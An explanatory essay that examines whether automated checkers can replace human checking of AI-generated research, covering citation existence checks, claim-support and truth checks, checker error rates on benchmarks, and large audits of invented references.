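# Whether automated verification can replace human checking of AI research outputs

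## What would it take for a machine to replace the human check?

Automated verification uses software to judge whether the claims and citations in a piece of research are right. It matters more now that AI systems write research themselves. An AI research output is a report, review or paper whose claims and citations come wholly or largely from an AI system. Some are short literature reviews requested by one person, while others are released in bulk. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in a single public repository in October 2026, and that only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a version that a computer can check step by step. Human referees cannot read that much in any reasonable time, so software will probably check most of it, if it is checked at all.

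A checker is a program that judges a citation or claim. Some checkers use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and others just look things up in a database. It is not yet known whether checkers can become reliable enough that people can rely on AI research outputs without checking them themselves.

Long cited reports usually come from a deep research system, an AI system that searches many sources and writes up what it finds. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides such a system into four parts. Query planning breaks the question into smaller ones. Information acquisition runs the searches, opens the pages and filters them. Memory management stores, updates and discards findings. Answer generation turns the remaining findings into a text with citations. The system repeats this loop many times. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026)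 models each step as a choice between planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising. In this model, the system adds each result to a running state and writes the report from that state at the end. When it writes a sentence, it may therefore have read the source dozens of steps earlier and may be working partly from its own summary. The most ambitious versions also propose hypotheses, run experiments and produce whole academic papers.

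### One sentence, five questions

In an invented example, a town council will soon vote on its speed limits and has ordered a report. The report includes the sentence "Lowering the urban speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h cuts pedestrian deaths by 40 per cent (Marlow and Dietz, 2019)."

An existence check tests whether the cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, mostly by comparing the title, authors, year and identifier with bibliographic databases. Some references are hard to classify as real or fake. If Marlow and Dietz did publish the paper, but in 2020 and in a different journal from the one cited, some people would call the reference fabricated and others would call it sloppy. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which presents a test set for reference checkers, found that moving the boundary between real and fake changes which checker ranks first.

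If the paper exists, a support check tests whether it contains what the sentence attributes to it. Marlow and Dietz might have counted injuries rather than deaths, or studied one city whose streets got speed bumps in the same year. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides this check into two parts for legal research reports, and the division works just as well in other fields. Fidelity is whether the report describes the source correctly, including its conditions and exceptions. Applicability is whether the source, correctly described, supports the particular claim. A report could summarise the one-city study perfectly and then use it to support a claim about all cities. Such failures are easy to miss because the link works and the page is about speed limits. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored working links, relevance and support separately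 for 14 models available by spring 2026, and found that a working link to a relevant page often accompanied a claim that the page did not support.

Even if the cited paper reports exactly what the sentence attributes to it, the claim can still be false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. For example, a 2023 reanalysis might have traced most of the fall in deaths to lighter traffic. A truth check therefore tests the claim against all available evidence. A true claim can also carry a citation that doesn't support it, so a careful checker needs to return two verdicts. The checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, require one verdict on the citation, based only on the original source, and another on the fact, based on everything available. They forbid using the extra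 sources to "repair" the citation verdict.

A truth check also needs a third answer besides right and wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels a statement "unknown" when a search finds too little evidence either way. Its truth check covers sentences with no citation, which a support check has to skip because there is no source to compare them with.

Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose the report says only that Marlow and Dietz found a 40 per cent reduction. The source supports this, but the report will still mislead the council if six other studies put the reduction near 10 per cent and it mentions none of them. A checker that works through the text item by item would find nothing to flag. To catch the omission, it would have to search the literature afresh and judge which missing studies a fair account would include.

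The check also depends on how the claim will be used. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) separates verification from "valuation", which means judging whether work is useful or relevant, and to whom. One decent study from one city is enough for a school essay but probably not for the council, and a national road-safety agency would want even more evidence. The sentence and its source don't settle how much is enough. A machine could offer an opinion, but somebody first has to tell it what the decision is and how serious a mistake would be.

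A pass at one of these levels is not evidence of a pass at the next, and it may not cover everything at its own level. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim as its author meant it, the artefact that the tool processes, and the verdict on that artefact. In mathematics, the artefact is a formal statement. For a citation, it is an extracted sentence plus whatever text the program fetched. The relevance test in Onweller and colleagues' framework, for instance, works on source text cut to 5,000 characters. A support check on text cut that short could be correct about the text it covered and still miss a limiting condition in a table on page 12.

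### Three meanings of "replace"

Much of the disagreement about replacing the human check comes from the word "replace", which can mean at least three things.

In the weakest form of replacement, the machine looks up 300 references, fetches the sources and lines up the passages, and a person judges the results. Kim and colleagues assume this arrangement when they write that every flag still needs human review.

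In a stronger sense, a machine replaces the human check when its pass is sufficient evidence, so nobody needs to look again. A passed item must then be at least as likely to be right as one that a careful person has checked. This is a claim about error rates, and it could hold for existence checks but not for support checks. A machine can replace the human check in the first sense without doing so in this one. For example, a program that does all the looking-up in a minute saves a great deal of labour, but its passes are not safe to rely on if it misses one fabricated reference in five.

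In the strongest sense, a machine replaces the human check if its pass relieves the person of responsibility for a bad citation. No error rate establishes that. An accountant may have excellent reasons to trust her software's arithmetic, but she still answers for the accounts. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes grades of verification for papers in information theory, ranging from no check, through checks by the authors and by an independent expert, to formal proof. A higher grade means better evidence, but under this scheme AI assistance "does not by itself transfer responsibility away from the authors".

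The second and third meanings are connected, though. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) keeps responsibility with humans and adds that only people who are able to check can bear it. If that is right, somebody who signs several hundred unread manuscripts is responsible in name only.

### Author, reviewer and reader

The answer also depends on whose check the machine is supposed to replace. The author who signs a paper has the broadest duty, which is to check every claim at every level. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of journal editors where the recurring test of acceptable AI use was whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it and could answer for every claim.

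A reviewer for a journal or conference is expected to give a paper a second look and has a few hours to do it. Checking that every listed reference exists suits this role well, but a false alarm can lead to an accusation against an honest author. The editors distinguished between using AI to help word a review and having it do the evaluation. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four roles for AI in reviewing: a tool for authors, a tool for reviewers, a supporting reviewer that writes its own report, and total automation. In the first two roles, a person remains fully responsible for the paper or the review, while in the third, people move from reviewing papers to deciding on them.

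A reader who relies on the work has less to check than the author or reviewer, since she only needs to check the claims she will use. But she alone must judge whether the result suits her purpose, because neither of them knows what that purpose is.

These roles depend on someone having already checked the work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe what happens when nobody has. They gave groups of AI agents a research area and told them to make progress, and within weeks had a body of notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. They argue that peer review was designed as a second check, and that no later stage was built to do the author's first one. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, call this backlog verification debt, meaning the checking that someone still has to do before anyone can rely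 on a claim.

The council's report is a small example of this. The clerk who ordered it from a deep research system is the first person to see it. No author has checked it, and no reviewer has screened it. If she forwards it under the council's letterhead, she takes on something close to an author's duty as well as a reader's. An automated checker would therefore have to do much more to replace the reader's check of an AI research output than of a journal article.

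### Counting a checker's mistakes

Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 citations, 50 of which are bad. The base rate (the share that is bad before any checking) is then 5 per cent. Suppose also that the checker flags 90 per cent of the bad citations (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
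| Good citations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Two more rates come from reading down the columns. The precision of flags is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad: 45 out of 140, or 32 per cent. The remaining error rate is the share of passed items that are in fact bad: 5 out of 860, or about 0.6 per cent. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the general formulas are:

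precision of flags = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

remaining error rate = *b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Precision and the remaining error rate both depend heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of 1,000 citations are bad, the same checker raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, a precision of 8 per cent. If 300 are bad, precision rises to 79 per cent, but the remaining error rate rises to 4.5 per cent. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes the same calculation for detectors of AI-made images. If 1 per cent of images are fake and a detector catches 90 per cent of them with a 1 per cent false alarm rate, about 48 per cent of the images it flags are fake. This is why Kim and colleagues, whose main test sets consist mostly of bad references, compare checkers on detection rate and false alarm rate, which do not depend on the share of bad references. They warn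 that precision collapses when bad references are as rare as they are in practice.

The precision of a checker's flags, meaning the share that mark real errors, mostly decides how much labour it saves, since someone has to look into each flag. Whether a pass is sufficient evidence depends on the remaining error rate, which is the share of passed items that are wrong. A low rate may reflect a careful writer rather than a good checker, because a program that passes everything has a remaining error rate equal to the base rate. Small rates also add up over a long text. At 0.6 per cent, a report with 100 passed citations has about a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one, if the errors are independent.

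In real use, nobody can find the 5 in the table without an expert audit of passed items or a planted-error test, which hides items with known answers among the real ones and counts how many the checker catches. Each of these rates applies to only one level of checking, so a good rate for checking existence is not evidence of how well the checker detects omissions.

### The main positions

Some argue that automated checkers will be enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira would let machines take over judging a kind of result once audits with the current model show that they judge it at least as well as people do. If a later audit showed otherwise, people would judge those results again.

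Another view is that automated checkers will suffice for only some outputs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) regard machine discovery as trustworthy where an independent verifier, such as a proof assistant, decides which results count. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) proposes giving software the tedious checking of references and leaving judgment to people.

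The third view is that automated checks can never be enough. Eigner and colleagues hold that no algorithm can always tell whether a check addressed the claim its author meant. Zong and Zhang hold that accountable human involvement will stay necessary even if AI becomes a much stronger verifier.

The first and third camps differ more in tone than in substance. Zong and Zhang write mainly about responsibility, and Gusev and Bernal Neira agree with them that a person or an institution must be responsible for acting on a review. The main disagreement is over what evidence is sufficient. Gusev and Bernal Neira think AI agents can judge whether a formal statement matches the paper's claim, with a measured error rate as for other questions. Eigner and colleagues reply, in effect, that an ambiguous sentence has no correct reading to measure against until the person responsible for it picks one.

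## Can a machine tell whether a cited source exists?

Of the checks described so far, the existence check is the simplest to automate because the program doesn't have to understand the research. Even so, many published false alarm rates are high, mainly because a missing record is weak evidence that a work does not exist.

### From a reference to a verdict

To check the council report's invented reference to Marlow and Dietz (2019), a program first extracts the reference from the document and splits it into title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and identifier. The identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. Extraction is easy if the author supplies a BibTeX file, a plain-text list of references with labelled fields, but much harder from a PDF, where a reference may run across a column or page break. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in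 *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, list bad extraction from PDFs among the common faults of the five checkers they tried. A small parsing bug can also make a correct reference look like misconduct. When Kim and colleagues converted some old ChatGPT citations for HALLMARK, their set of test references, their parser dropped the last author from references of the form "A, B, & C", and their checker then flagged correct references for leaving authors out.

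Next, the program queries several databases. Common choices are Crossref, which registers DOIs, the broad indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the computer science bibliography DBLP, and the preprint server arXiv. None of them covers everything. Kim and colleagues left books, chapters and websites out of one test set because database-backed checkers could not resolve them. A search can also miss a paper that is in the database if the report translates its title. If Marlow and Dietz had published in Portuguese and the report gave their title in English, the two titles would share hardly any words.

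Databases also go down or reject requests. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, 53.7 per cent of references had at least one lookup that never finished. With proper access keys and a slower pace of requests, that fell to 10 per cent. If a program treats a failed lookup as "no record found", an outage will cause it to wrongly flag real sources as nonexistent.

The program then compares what it found with the reference. Kim and colleagues' rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, scores each candidate record, with title similarity counting for 70 per cent and author overlap for 30 per cent. It then compares the best candidate with the reference field by field. A loose comparison accepts a title with one word changed, while a strict one rejects a real paper over a missing subtitle. Journal abbreviations such as "ACM Trans. Graph." caused many of bibtex-updater's false alarms.

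Finally, the program has to decide what a missing record means. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references. Its first title search left 4.9 per cent of them unmatched. Removing items that were not academic works cut this to 2.33 per cent, and a second search with cleaned-up titles cut it to 1.54 per cent. A program that stopped after the first search would have flagged one reference in 20, most of them genuine. The audit's last step, a Google Scholar search, accepts a title without a matching record if several papers cite it, so an invented reference that enough authors have copied would pass.

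Some checkers skip the databases and ask a language model whether it recognises the work. These do badly on papers newer than the model. Kim and colleagues compared false alarm rates for papers from 2021–2023 and 2024–2025. The rate rose from 41 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 15 to 76 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, but stayed at 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. On real biomedical papers dated 2026, each of the eleven models tested wrongly flagged at least 94 per cent. In 89 per cent of those false alarms, the model gave the date as its reason, for example that 2026 was in the future. Reminding models of their training cutoff in the prompt reduced false alarms, but mostly because the models then declined to give a verdict. Databases also lag on recent papers, so using them does not fully solve the problem.

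### Error rates on HALLMARK

HALLMARK contains 2,526 references, 1,036 good and 1,490 bad. The bad ones cover 14 types of error, from a DOI that leads nowhere to a title that is off by a word. Most are real references that Kim and colleagues altered, and only 108 come from documented cases. The table shows results on the main public part, which has 513 good and 606 bad references. Its last two columns show the precision of flags and the remaining error rate, calculated with the formulas at a base rate of 2 per cent, which Kim and colleagues treat as realistic for a conference.

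| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision of flags | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
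| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% | 0.02% |

Except where noted in the table, the language models answered without looking anything up. The best model depends on which of the last two columns matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the models that worked alone, because it rarely flags anything. But a reference it passes is about five times as likely to be bad as one Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes.

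Most models caught nearly all of the crude fabrications but struggled with real papers that were cited with the wrong authors or slightly wrong titles. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested checkers on 341 journal citations that ChatGPT had actually produced for a 2023 study covering 42 topics. In that test, bibtex-updater caught all 139 wholly invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94 per cent of the bad citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58 per cent of those from the stronger GPT-4, which invented fewer works and made subtler mistakes. If that pattern holds for later models, errors will become rarer but harder to catch. However, the pattern is based on only two old models and few examples.

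These scores apply only to the systems tested, as they were at the time. The newest models Kim and colleagues tried were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they tested on only 100 references and without lookups. At their best settings, the models caught between 64 and 70 per cent of the bad references, and none raised more than one false alarm on the 30 good ones. Thirty references are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent. These models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, so the table doesn't show the limit of what a language model can do.

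A model's performance at checking citations can change even when its name stays the same. Between May and September 2026, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate rose from 78.1 to 91.6 per cent and its false alarm rate from 12.7 to 16.1 per cent, with the same prompt and settings. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the service behind the model name. A conference that tested its checker in spring would therefore need to test it again before using it in autumn. In a separate test on 150 references, rewording the instructions changed some models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

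### Why database searches led to more false alarms

Giving a model access to databases can increase its false alarms. Letting GPT-5.1 search raised its detection rate, as the table shows, but also raised its false alarm rate. Sonnet 4.6 did worse, flagging 43.1 per cent of good references with bibtex-updater available as a tool, against 12.7 per cent without it in the same month.

Kim and colleagues trace this to the models' tendency to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though real papers are routinely missing from one database or another. To test this explanation, they ran the same title searches in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv without the language model and tried different rules for flagging. Flagging references missing from at least one database caught 83.5 per cent of bad references but also flagged 72.9 per cent of good ones. Flagging only those missing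 from all three cut false alarms to 4.9 per cent but caught only 25.1 per cent of bad references, because a search still finds a real title cited with the wrong authors or venue.

A good rule flags a citation, as bibtex-updater does, if the work cannot be found anywhere or if a detail contradicts the record, such as a DOI that belongs to a different paper. How often false alarms occur also depends on the material. GPT-5.1 using bibtex-updater had a false alarm rate of 4.5 per cent on the old ChatGPT citations, against 47 per cent on the main test. The good references in the old set were journal articles that databases cover well, so the model rarely had to interpret a partial match.

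The best result in the table comes from a two-stage design in which bibtex-updater checks every reference and Sonnet 4.6 examines only those left unsettled, with up to five lookups for each. On the main public part, the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 references. Sonnet classified 151 of the remaining 237 as bad and 2 as good, and returned no verdict on the other 84. If all 84 count as flagged, the combination catches 99.0 per cent of bad references with a false alarm rate of 3.7 per cent.

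That result is less impressive than it looks. Sonnet cleared only 2 of the 237 references it received, so flagging all of them without consulting it would have given almost the same score. The score came almost entirely from the first stage, which the test favoured in two ways. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's error types, so they describe its scores as an upper bound. They also included a good reference in the benchmark only after confirming its title in at least two databases, which makes failure to find a record much stronger evidence of fabrication in this test than in an ordinary reference list.

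Results on other data are still fairly good. On a second public part of HALLMARK, detection stayed at 99.0 per cent and the false alarm rate rose to 5.8 per cent. On biomedical papers from 2021–2023, bibtex-updater alone reached no verdict on 71 per cent of good references. Adding the second stage gave a verdict on every good reference, with 97.5 per cent detection and 18.9 per cent false alarms. The design seems sound to me in outline, but I wouldn't expect a false alarm rate of 3.7 per cent in a new field.

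### Five tools on three real documents

Badalova and Mayr ran a smaller test that is closer to everyday use. They checked 104 references from three scholarly documents by hand, found 71 good and 33 problematic, and then ran five available tools on them. They also gave whole PDFs to the tools that accepted them.

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
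| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart here. That may be partly because HalRef is designed for papers in the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences.

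These false alarm rates are far higher than the 5 per cent that bibtex-updater reached on HALLMARK. Part of the gap probably comes from extraction, which causes many of the errors and which HALLMARK avoids by supplying clean BibTeX entries. The results are good evidence that tools like these raise many false alarms on ordinary documents, but weak evidence about which tool is best, because the sample is small and 26 of the 33 bad references come from one document.

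### How many references are invented?

The two largest audits give very different figures for how often cited sources don't exist. Zhao and colleagues searched three preprint archives and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, for references whose titles match no known work. Some references failed to match long before chatbots existed, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the unmatched rate from before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent in arXiv and 1.91 per cent in the social science archive SSRN.

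From these rates they estimate 146,932 invented citations across the four archives in 2025. This figure is a statistical excess, not a count of identified fakes, and it assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method can't show that any particular reference is invented, but a steady level of matching errors cancels out. Many papers had one or two invented references among otherwise real ones, which makes them hard to spot by skimming a list.

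Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in 2026. As Badalova and Mayr summarise it, they checked 97.1 million references that carried a DOI or PubMed identifier, in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They counted a reference as fabricated if its details did not match its identifier and its title appeared in none of the major databases. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Badalova and Mayr give the total as 4,046 fabricated references, while Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406. Both give the number of affected papers as 2,810.

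Either total works out to roughly one reference in 23,000. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370. The periods differ and the rate was rising, but that can't explain such a large gap. The gap probably arises because the Lancet audit skipped about 28 million references without identifiers, and an invented work has no identifier of its own. Practical Neurology lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations and adds that the audit's validation measured precision but not the detection rate. The Lancet figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

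In other audits, people verify only the citations that software flags as suspicious. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) applied this method to about 740,000 citations in papers from six computational linguistics conferences and found roughly 300 affected papers. That total is also a lower bound, because nobody checked the citations that the software did not flag.

Neither of the large audits gives the base rate of invented citations in AI research outputs, since most papers in these archives have human authors who wrote or at least picked their references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of the citations they generated, though many of those models are now old. A deep research system that opens the pages it cites should invent far fewer works, but the rate has to be measured for each system.

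### Who pays for each kind of mistake

In September, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.6 per cent for detection and 16.1 per cent for false alarms. At those rates, if 2 per cent of 10,000 references cited sources that don't exist, it would catch about 183 of the 200 false references and wrongly flag about 1,578 of the 9,800 real ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad references | 183 | 17 | 200 |
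| Good references | 1,578 | 8,222 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,761 | 8,239 | 10,000 |

Only about 10 per cent of the flags (183 of 1,761) are correct, and about 0.2 per cent of the passed references (17 of 8,239) are bad. If errors are independent, a list of 50 passed references has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one bad one.

For a conference, the problem is false alarms. Kim and colleagues estimate that a large machine learning conference receives about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. At the rates above, Sonnet would raise about 79,000 false alarms, and the two-stage design would raise about 18,000 even at its best score. If those 18,000 were spread independently across references, about 85 per cent of papers whose references are all genuine would receive at least one. In practice they would cluster, because some kinds of reference are much easier to confirm than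 others. Averaged over 18 checkers, the false alarm rate in HALLMARK was 44 per cent for papers from the ICML conference and 9 per cent for papers from CVPR. Every CVPR entry had a DOI and no ICML entry did. An author who cites good work that lacks an identifier is therefore more likely to come under suspicion.

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions with an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate. They advise venues to let a person decide what each flag means, so the checker would replace human checking only in the weakest sense. Because few flags are right at realistic base rates, leaving the decision to a person seems to be the only defensible way for a venue to use current checkers.

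A reader, unlike a venue, may have only one report to check. If it has 50 references and the base rate is 2 per cent, Sonnet will raise about nine flags, of which about eight are false. Looking up nine references by hand is tedious but feasible. A bad reference that the checker passed can do the reader more harm, because she has no reason to look at it again. False alarms mostly burden the venue, so it might reasonably choose a checker that flags little, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader should prefer one that flags too much, because she is mostly harmed by misses.

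The reader's 10 per cent chance of a bad reference among 50 that passed also depends on the base rate, so the same checker can be good enough for one system's reports and nearly useless for another's. At arXiv's base rate of 0.39 per cent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. With a writing system that invents a fifth of its references, at the low end of the older experiments, it rises to about 70 per cent.

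### What counts as an invented reference?

All these rates depend on which references count as bad, and there is no agreement on that. Four of HALLMARK's 14 error types are inaccurate descriptions of real works, such as references that name the wrong conference or omit some authors. Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checker set-ups, counting any flag on such a reference as a false accusation, and 16 changed rank. The two-stage design had ranked first with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.67, just behind bibtex-updater alone at 0.69, because it had flagged nearly all the inaccurate descriptions of real works.

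Conferences and audits define hallucinated references differently. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title, and a wrong venue or a swapped author list does not count. ICLR's description also covers references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counted a reference only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and the reference contained demonstrably fabricated details. It did not count incomplete references if the details they gave were correct and the work could be identified.

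The right definition depends on the purpose of the check. A conference that may reject a paper needs a narrow definition, because rejecting it comes close to accusing someone of misconduct. A copy-editor needs a definition broad enough to include every error. For the council clerk, a wrong journal name matters little if she can still find Marlow and Dietz's paper, but if the reference leads to nothing, she has no evidence for the claim.

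## Can a machine tell whether a claim is supported and true?

Once the council clerk has found Marlow and Dietz's paper, she still has to check whether it reports a 40 per cent cut in pedestrian deaths and whether other research agrees. A program that does this for her must find the relevant evidence and then judge it. Early checkers often failed to find the evidence. Newer ones read whole documents, and many of their remaining mistakes involve claims that a source only partly supports.

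### Matching claims to snippets

In the older design, the program splits a text into small factual claims, searches the web for each one, compares the claim with the short extracts the search engine returns, and gives a verdict. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) splits a chatbot's answer into single facts and sends Google one query after another about each. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) skips unverifiable sentences, such as opinions, and checks the rest in a single pass.

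This works for "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", because many web pages say so in one sentence. The evidence for a research claim is seldom in one sentence. Suppose the council's report says that lower limits save more lives on wide roads than on narrow ones. The evidence might be two rows of a table on page 9, plus a definition of "wide" in the methods section. A search extract is unlikely to contain both, so the checker finds no match and marks the claim as unsupported.

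Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters on DeepFact-Bench, their benchmark of sentences from deep research reports. The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and control theory, including 120 that the researchers altered to be wrong. A sentence counts as supported only if evidence backs every part of it.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
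|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 77% | 63% |
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | 56% | 11% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 80% | 8% |

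Precision here is the share of passed claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that pass. The last two columns are calculated from the first three, with unsupported claims counted as the bad items.

About 60 per cent of the claims are supported, so a program that passed every claim would be more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. SAFE catches about as many unsupported claims as the best checker in the table, but it also flags more than half of the supported ones. GPT Researcher, a deep research system that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, passes nearly everything because it tends to accept a source on the right topic as support.

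### Reading before judging

DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, first reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means in context. It then runs several broad searches, and a language model summarises each document found. Next, it generates follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries. For the council's sentence, one question might be whether Marlow and Dietz counted deaths or injuries. If there is still not enough evidence, it searches again, for at most two rounds in these tests. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons. Huang and colleagues say the follow-up questions bring out the technical distinctions that determine whether a source supports a claim.

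All this reading is expensive. With GPT-4.1, checking each claim took about 517,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and cost $1.16, so a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 to check. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to 21 cents a claim and barely changed the false alarm rate, but the detection rate fell from about 77 to 56 per cent.

Even with GPT-5, 12 per cent of the claims that passed were bad. The altered sentences inflate that figure. Of all the unaltered claims, 27 per cent were unsupported. If the checker catches natural errors as often as altered ones, it would pass about 72 of every 100 unaltered claims, and about 5 of those 72 would be bad. The sample also had a disproportionate share of claims that looked risky, so the error rate in an ordinary report should be somewhat lower. GPT-5 is well behind the strongest models of December 2026, and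 a newer model in the same design would probably score higher.

However, the test favours DeepFact-Eval. Experts settled the final labels by reviewing the verdicts of three checkers in turn, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. If a wrong verdict from DeepFact-Eval persuaded an expert, the test now scores that verdict as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that updating labels this way can tune a benchmark to a checker's tendencies, and they plan fresh expert audits to correct for it.

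Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on older datasets that other researchers had labelled, and re-examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels. On SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, it disagreed on 29 of 188 claims, for an accuracy of 84.6 per cent. In 12 of the 29, the abstract did not justify the label. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the abstract covered mainly common variants and mentioned a rare one that may raise the risk. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for the dataset's label and the checker's verdict without knowing which was which. They could not settle 7, agreed with the dataset in 6 and agreed with the checker in 4. Extending that ratio to all 17, Huang and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 94.7 per cent. On a second dataset, Factcheck-Bench, the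 same process raised the figure from 82 to 93 per cent.

This kind of re-audit can only raise a checker's score, because nobody rechecked the claims where the checker and the label agreed, even though both could be wrong. Still, many of the checker's apparent errors seem to have been labeling errors. Once a checker is this good, an old test with imperfect labels can't measure much further improvement.

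### How often does the cited source back the claim?

DeepFact-Eval may use any source it finds, but a support check must use the source the report cites. The best-known results from such checks are discouraging. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on research questions drawn from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94 per cent of links worked. For all 11 frontier models, more than 80 per cent of the pages were relevant. Yet the share of claims the judge found supported ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

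The share also fell when the system searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and page visits) for two models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is about 42 percentage points, while the rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which the model still finds good pages but mixes up their contents.

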